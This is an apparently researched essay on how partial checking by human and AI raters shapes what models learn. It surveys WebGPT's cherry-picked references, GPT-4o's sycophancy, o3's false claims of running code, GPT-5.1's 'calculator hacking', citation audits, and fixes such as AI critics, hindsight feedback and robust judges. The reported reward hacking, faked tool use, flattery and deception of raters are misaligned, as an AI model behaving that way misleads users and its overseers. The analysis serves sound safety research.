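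The link to training is unusually direct here, because the robot learned from the raters' choices and OpenAI fixed the behaviour by changing what the raters could see. But OpenAI gives no figures, so we don't know how often the robot used the trick or whether the trick appeared in every run. The failure was also easy to discover, because anyone viewing the scene from another angle would have noticed the empty hand.

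### WebGPT and the choice of references

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages from the pages they found, and write answers based on those quotes. Raters made about 21,500 comparisons between answers. They judged factual accuracy by whether the quoted passages supported the claims, without doing their own research. The researchers chose this procedure because it is easier than checking arbitrary claims and produces more agreement among raters. The reward model also received the quotes, unlike the standard reward models described earlier.

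WebGPT's raters therefore had a practical way to check whether the quotes supported the model's claims, but not to check what the model had left out. Suppose the model finds ten pages about a food supplement, seven reporting that the supplement doesn't work and three reporting that it does. If the model quotes only the three, a rater who compares every claim with its quote will find full support for a misleading answer.

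Nakano and colleagues wrote that WebGPT's training procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly reflect the evidence. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They added that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce such edits if they ever occurred. WebGPT could only search and follow links, so it had no direct way to edit pages.

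The paper reports "early signs" of cherry-picking, namely that WebGPT tended to accept the assumptions built into a question. This is weak evidence about the effect of the ratings, because GPT-3 may already have had the same tendency and the paper doesn't measure how selectively the model quoted before and after the ratings were used. The best version of WebGPT learned to browse by imitating people, without reinforcement learning on the ratings. It then wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model, which was trained on the ratings, picked one. The ratings could therefore make a cherry-picked answer more likely to be selected, but they couldn't make this version write such answers more often.

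WebGPT seems to have been an improvement overall. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and it gave more truthful answers than GPT-3 to questions designed around common misconceptions. The researchers believed it also hallucinated less on ordinary questions, but they didn't test this directly because raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations.

### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

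In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

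A simple calculation illustrates how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.7 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher when

0.2w > 0.1(1 − w), or w > 1/3

Below that weight, the candid answer still scores higher. A threshold like this could explain why changes that looked beneficial individually caused trouble when combined, as OpenAI suspects.

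The users who gave these ratings could read the whole answer but couldn't see whether the advice would turn out well. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But the episode is only partly a case of partial verification, because some users probably just liked it when the model agreed with them, and closer checking wouldn't have changed their ratings.

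OpenAI's decision to release the update is a clearer case. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI inferred this cause and calls its explanation an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings would have required training the same update without them. OpenAI reports no such comparison in its post-mortem.

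### False claims about using tools

Also in April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool to do so. When users questioned these claims, the model tended to defend them. A rater who sees only the final answer can't tell whether any code ran.

OpenAI trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Transluce suggested that rewarding correct final answers could encourage models to guess and to claim they used tools when they hadn't. This is plausible, but Transluce tested the model from outside OpenAI and couldn't compare the effects of different rewards.

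A later case at OpenAI has a better-documented cause. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which OpenAI staff called "calculator hacking". According to an OpenAI explanation quoted by the forum commenter Jayjader, a bug in training had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Calculator hacking accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release.

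This closely resembles a rater who checks that links open. The reward apparently depended on whether the model had used the browser, so using it for a trivial sum could earn credit without any research. The model was faking, because it also behaved as if it had done a search. OpenAI states the cause as a fact, without the caveats in its account of GPT-4o, and it is in a good position to know because it can inspect its own reward. However, OpenAI doesn't mention a comparison run with the bug fixed in the quoted passage.

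Calculator hacking was rare but still present in GPT-5.4. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns, or about one in 2,800, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had predicted 1.7 per 100,000 by having the model continue real conversations from an earlier deployment. AI graders counted the cases, so both figures depend on how well those graders recognise the behaviour.

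### Audits of cited answers

Unsupported citations are far more common than calculator hacking. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, only 39% to 77% of the leading models' citations supported the text, although nearly all the links opened. In other audits, too, links worked much more often than they supported the text.

Some links from commercial systems lead to pages that probably never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked links from ten older commercial systems and found that 5% to 18% didn't work. They counted a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page, and 3% to 13% of all links met this test. Some of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

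The highest rate came from the deep-research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cited an average of 113 links per question. For four OpenAI models with web search, the archive had no copy of any of the dead pages. Rao and colleagues think these models may have generated addresses instead of taking them from search results.

Invented references were much rarer in biomedicine. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) examined 4,863 citations from three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, as they worked on unsolved research questions. Only 0.7% of the identifiers were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones pointed to papers that didn't support the claim. In one answer, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective and cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial. Only the identifier was wrong, which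 looks more like carelessness than an attempt to make a false claim convincing.

An older audit of seven models gives a higher figure. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), 50% to 90% of responses weren't fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The second figure is lower partly because it counts statements rather than whole responses. If 30% of statements lack support and errors occur independently, about 83% of five-statement responses will contain at least one unsupported statement.

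The measured failure rate depends just as much on how partial support is counted. Jeong's judge found full support for 37.4% of the real citations, partial support for 46.7% and no support for 15.9%. If partial support counted as failure, the failure rate would be about 63% instead of 16%. Onweller and colleagues used a judge that could only pass or fail a citation and failed uncertain cases, so some of the failed citations may have had partial support.

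Their method also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, the judge compares all four with the linked page. This is reasonable if the author meant the link to cover the whole paragraph, but it produces up to three false failures if the author meant it only for the last sentence.

AI judges are another source of uncertainty. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. When Jeong replaced the main judge, GLM-5.1, with Claude Opus 4.7, the measured rate of unsupported citations fell from 15.9% to 10.6%. A small check by people without medical expertise found an even lower rate. The main judge read only titles and abstracts, but this probably made little difference, since the rate was 16.1% in a test on 149 citations with the full papers.

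These problems make the exact level of support uncertain, but they hardly affect the conclusion that a working link is weak evidence for a claim. The audited models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Causes of the gap other than ratings

Training on ratings from people who check only links could produce this pattern, but search tools could also produce it without such training. A search engine normally returns pages that exist, so a model only has to copy their addresses to provide working links. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, all the links from Pixtral Large opened, even though that model produced a cited report in only 17% of attempts.

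A developer can also reduce dead links without retraining the model. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and let them correct their answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The tool doesn't check whether a page supports the claim, so it could easily widen the gap between how many links work and how many support their claims.

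The amount of searching also has a large effect. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models and measured the share of citations that supported their claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

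More than half of GPT-5.4's decline occurred between 2 and 10 calls. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each figure, and some samples may have been small. For example, Claude's results at 10 calls (92.3% of links working and 74.4% of claims supported) match 36 and 29 out of 39 citations. Small differences between rows could therefore be due to chance, but GPT-5.4's overall drop is too large to be explained that way.

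Each column covers a single trained model, so a change in training can't explain the decline. If support can vary this much for the same model, an audit in one setting is weak evidence of what its training rewarded. Part of the decline may also come from how the audit assigns citations, if reports based on more searches contain more uncited sentences.

Still, the table doesn't rule out an effect of ratings, because training may have shaped how the model handles many sources. If raters checked short answers carefully but only opened the links in long reports, training would have rewarded careful reading less for long reports. Support would then fall as the model searched more, as it does in the table.

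The design of the system around the model matters too. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems that divide the work among several AI agents. Typically, some agents search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers compared each agent's sentences with the material it had received.

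Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of them. The difficulty of the task seems to matter more than the strength of the model. In another system, MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano had an error rate of 0.9% when summarising single documents, while the stronger GPT-5 mini had an error rate of 62% when writing chapters from many notes.

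Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations, not false statements. The orchestrator introduced about 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Roughly 31% of those were claims that the orchestrator's material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. An AI judge classified the errors, and its labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

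Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it passages from the sources instead of another agent's notes. The share of claims with supporting citations rose by 5% without any retraining, so these two design choices explain only a small part of the problem.

Onweller and colleagues ran all their models in a similar set-up, yet support among the leading ones varied by 38 percentage points. Ratings could explain the gap, but so could model size, pretraining data, training on search tasks with known answers, or the number of citations a model tends to write.

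Some evidence suggests that a model could learn to cite without learning to use its sources. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026) on a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A reward for visible citations might therefore make a model cite more without making it rely more on the passages it cites. This makes the explanation based on ratings more plausible, but it doesn't show that ratings had this effect in any released system.

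### Comparing checkpoints from the same training run

A developer could test that explanation by auditing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The first checkpoint should be saved before any training on ratings, but after the model can write cited reports, perhaps from imitating examples. Wen and colleagues made a similar before-and-after comparison, but with small models that had no search tools.

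Every checkpoint would need the same questions, limit on tool calls and stored search results. Otherwise, a change in how much the model searches could look like a change in how carefully it reads. People would have to compare a sample of claims with the sources and record partial support separately. They would also have to count the claims, because a model that makes twice as many can have a lower share supported but more supported claims in total.

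Even this comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the ratings, since other parts of training could change citations too. The developer would need to train a second copy from the same starting checkpoint, changing only the ratings so that they depended on support. If support fell in the first copy but not in the second, the ratings would be the likely cause. If it rose in both but more in the second, surface checks would merely have limited the improvement.

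The developer could test for faking by giving raters unsupported claims from each checkpoint, matched by topic and type of error, and seeing whether the raters accept more of the claims from later checkpoints. The raters shouldn't know which checkpoint a claim came from.

Detecting a drop in support from 60% to 55% with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, would take a sample of about 1,500 citations per checkpoint if errors are independent. Errors in the same report probably tend to occur together, which would increase the number needed.

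Large developers already have some of the necessary tools. The simulation method of Williams and colleagues takes real conversations and has a different model write the next response, so developers could also use it to compare two checkpoints on identical requests. But the method's largest errors, including the 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, seem to come mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Answers with citations depend heavily on what search tools return, so a developer would have to reproduce those tools accurately before trusting the comparison.

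## Experiments with deeper, later or assisted checking

If shallow ratings harm a model, better ratings should improve it. Researchers have tried combining a few careful labels with many cheap ones, giving raters an AI assistant, asking for ratings after the consequences are clear, and redesigning the check. Only some of these researchers trained a model on the improved ratings. The others tested whether the ratings became more accurate, but not what a model would learn from them.

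### Many cheap labels and a few careful ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many cheap, shallow labels or a few careful ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested different mixtures of the two. They priced a careful label at $1 and a cheap one at $0.10. The careful labels were the datasets' correct answers, and the cheap ones came from a much smaller model that made mistakes. They trained Llama 3 8B on language tasks with two possible answers, using the cheap labels first and then the careful ones.

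| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a small budget, cheap labels worked better because there was only enough money for a few careful ones, too few to teach the task. On a large budget, cheap labels were a waste of money. On budgets in between, cheap labels improved the model until adding more stopped helping, and careful labels then improved it further. The best mixture at $257 works out to roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 careful ones, so about half the money went on careful labels.

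Choosing which examples got a careful label helped only a little. When Mallen and Belrose picked the examples the model was least sure about after the cheap stage, accuracy with a $257 budget rose from 77% to 79%, which could be chance. Accuracy didn't improve at the larger budgets.

Larger models seemed to need fewer careful labels. On a test of general knowledge, a few hundred were enough to bring out most of the knowledge in Llama 3 70B, but they did not reliably do the same for the 8B version. A capable model may already be able to tell whether a page supports a claim, in which case a modest number of careful labels could make it useful for judging citations.

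But the cheap labels in this experiment were informative about the right answer, whereas a link check may reveal almost nothing about whether the source supports the claim. The model also only classified texts that people had written. A policy that writes its own text can learn to produce outputs that cheap labels get wrong, and this experiment couldn't show whether a few careful labels would prevent that.

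### Sending uncertain cases to people

An AI rater can help identify which work needs a careful check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers took the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They used human verdicts only for the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower.

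On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of human raters 71.3%. Combining the two brought accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. These results are slightly inflated because the researchers chose a threshold that worked well on the same sentences.

With better-equipped human raters, accuracy reached 91.3%. That still leaves about 167 wrong verdicts, and the AI rater was confident in roughly three quarters of them, so no person's verdict could correct those. A policy trained on these ratings could get undeserved credit by writing more sentences that the AI rater confidently misjudges. Developers could discourage this by auditing a random share of the confident cases, but most audits would find no errors because the AI is right in about 92% of those cases.

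Routing also fails if the AI is at least as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined people with GPT-5 mini on questions from eight datasets and gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, which was not statistically significant. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have gained almost nine points.

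On the three datasets that tested whether raters could detect deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. That is a bad sign for training, because a policy that learns to mislead its judge will probably lead the judge into errors it is confident about.

### AI critics for human raters

Routing can improve on the AI only where people judge better than it does, so another approach is to help people judge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote comments on mistakes in code. To obtain programs with known mistakes, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on those ratings.

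OpenAI also asked contractors to review code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each. They still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to shorter reviews, unfamiliar libraries and bugs that were hard to find. More time alone would not solve the last two problems.

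The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". If the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly.

The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the gap partly reflects the critic's ability to pick out bad answers. Some reviewers may also have believed a false criticism. Even so, this is direct evidence that answers with serious errors received top marks in real training data.

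CriticGPT also invented bugs. When contractors edited its critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. OpenAI did not train a policy on the assisted ratings, which would have been expensive. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own and make training worse.

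### Raters who trust the assistant too much

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* shows how much this deference depends on what raters see. The researchers tested nine displays for the sentences the AI was unsure about.

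The best display contained only search results and quotations from web pages. When the AI's verdict was right, raters with this display were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Raters with the display no longer had to find quotations, but they still had to compare each one with the sentence.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw them did significantly worse than unaided raters, so the additions brought no reliable gain overall. Raters who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts did not over-rely on either, but did no better than without help.

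The evidence display raised the combined accuracy of people and AI to the 91.3% mentioned above, although part of that gain may come from practice. Raters from earlier rounds could take part again, and in a later round the combined accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters. By then, the evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy, and a display with the AI's verdict and confidence reduced it, so an assistant that helps new raters can make experienced ones less accurate.

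Xu and colleagues showed raters the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. The raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance. But on average the raters did no worse on the AI's mistakes than they had without help, so the result is clearer evidence that they failed to catch errors than that trusting the AI did harm.

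In another version, GPT-5 mini split each question into smaller ones and passed the uncertain ones to people. This did not improve results on any of the deception datasets. For a conversation about gardening, for example, its questions covered the gardening advice but never whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An assistant that chooses what raters look at can therefore recreate partial verification, even if the raters answer every question carefully.

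### Ratings after the outcome

Sometimes raters give a rating before the evidence exists. A shopper can't tell whether advice was good until the product arrives. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) delays the rating until after a simulated outcome. It uses the kind of shop described earlier, where only the assistant sees each product's features.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the user. It talked to the assistant, decided whether to buy something, and compared the service with that in another conversation. It made this comparison immediately in one version of the training, but in the other it first found out whether the product had the feature it needed.

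The researchers scored the result by what users actually got. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. For Llama 2 7B, immediate feedback led to an average of −0.71, so at least 71% of the simulated users bought a product without the feature they needed. With delayed feedback, the average was 0.18.

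The researchers then recruited 200 people to try two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained with each kind of feedback.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The experiment is unusually clear evidence that changing the check can change what a model learns, because the two training versions differed in what the rater knew. However, a simulated user gave all the training feedback, and people tested only the finished models.

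Delayed feedback works because the assistant's claims can't change whether the product has the feature. The simulation doesn't have to be very good, at least in this shop. The average score was 0.12 when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself and 0.18 with the larger simulator.

Consequences are harder to simulate for research reports than for the shop, where a table of features determines whether a purchase was good. To simulate a reader discovering that a claim in a report is false, someone first has to find out that it is false, which is the check the rater skipped. Developers could instead wait for real consequences, but these may take months to appear, and readers may never trace them back to the report.

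Users also learn only about the options they chose. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If training feedback has the same gap, an assistant could protect its ratings by talking users out of purchases, much as the booking assistant in an earlier experiment discouraged trips after a failed booking.

### Judges that see less

Giving a judge more information doesn't always help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Huawei to answer questions about images and hid some information from the AI judge.

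Suppose a question asks what time a clock shows. A language model reads the answer and extracts the stated time, without seeing the clock or the correct time. A program then compares the extracted time with the correct one. If a program can't test a criterion, an AI judge compares the answer with a reference text, also without seeing the image. The total score is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion, so extra detail can't make up for a basic mistake.

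A judge that has the right answer may give credit to a response that never commits to that answer. To test for this, the researchers wrote several kinds of faulty responses, 250 of each, and measured how often the judge wrongly gave them credit.

| Version of the judge | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
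| Image visible | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

On ordinary responses, all four versions were about 95% accurate, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown these differences. The differences matter more in training, where the policy can learn to produce whichever faulty responses earn credit. Even with every safeguard, the judge gave undeserved credit in 18% of the adversarial cases.

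Training with the full system raised the model's average on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Rewarding only correct final answers raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4. The researchers did not train a policy with individual safeguards removed, so the extra gain may come from more detailed feedback rather than from a judge that is harder to fool.

The method also needs reference answers. Yu and colleagues could hide the image from the judge because the reference already contained what it needed. In a citation check, the cited page is the reference, so the judge has to see it. A similar separation might still help if one model wrote down exactly what the report claims before a second model compared that claim with the page. The second model would then be less likely to read the page's content into a vague sentence in the report.

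### Hidden tests and bonuses

Human raters also need a reason to use the checks available to them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies the common method of hiding questions with known answers among a rater's ordinary work and paying a bonus to raters who do well on them.

In the paper's model, adding hidden questions reduces the uncertainty about who earns the bonus only slowly if raters' effort is to stay at the desired level. With n questions, this uncertainty, measured as a variance, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). It would shrink exponentially with n if effort were fixed, but a more reliable test lets raters relax until they are only just good enough to pass.

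An experiment with 90 raters compared realistic hidden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Raters who passed the realistic questions were more accurate on their other work than those who failed, and this gap was larger than the one for the attention checks. The realistic questions were therefore better at identifying careful raters, but the comparison doesn't show that they made anyone more careful.

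Liu and colleagues choose test questions whose answer pairs are those where a reward model predicts with most confidence which answer people prefer. This avoids questions with no clear answer, but it may favour pairs where one answer looks better at a glance. A rater could pass such a test without ever opening a source. Testing whether raters read the sources would require pairing a polished report that contains an unsupported claim with a plainer report without that claim. Making such pairs takes work, as it did when OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs into code by hand.

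Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves, because preference questions often have no correct answer. They also compare a single bonus with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. When the company monitors n items, its loss from not seeing the rater's effort directly shrinks as 1/n with proportional pay and as 1/√(n log n) with the bonus. If these rates hold exactly, going from 25 to 100 monitored items cuts the loss by 75% with proportional pay and by about 58% with the bonus.

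Both papers treat carelessness as noise in a rater's choices. But a rater who always counts links without opening them isn't noisy, and would easily pass a consistency check. Paying raters in proportion to measured quality could make the problem worse if the measure leaves out whether the links support the claims, as with the teachers' bonuses in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

### Costs and causes

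The table compares how these changes work for each of the three causes of partial checking, and what they cost.

| Change | Rater skips the check | Rater can't judge the content | Rater can't see the content | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some careful labels | Helps | Needs a more expert rater | Needs a rater with access | Expert time |
| AI evidence or critiques | Helps by reducing the work | Helps, but raters may defer to the AI | Helps if the AI has access | Building the assistant, plus rater time |
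| Feedback after the outcome | Helps if the outcome is hard to ignore | Helps if the outcome is easier to judge | Helps | Waiting, or a simulation |
| Program checks | Helps | Helps where a reference answer exists | Helps where a reference answer exists | Criteria and reference answers |
| Hidden tests and bonuses | Helps if the tests require the deep check | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Test items and bonuses |

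Assisted checking is still slow. In the fact-checking experiment, raters who had evidence averaged about 15 ratings an hour. With five or six ratings per sentence, each sentence sent to people took 20 to 25 minutes of paid time. If a report makes 40 claims and the AI has low confidence in 15% of them, checking those six would take two hours or more. Hidden tests cost less per report because a company can give the same questions to many raters, and Liu and colleagues suggest using only a few dozen to a hundred.

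A rater with an AI assistant may appear diligent while just accepting its verdicts, and when the assistant is right, the rater's agreement doesn't reveal whether they checked. Developers can also combine these methods by adding hidden questions that the assistant is known to get wrong, which would show whether raters still check for themselves.
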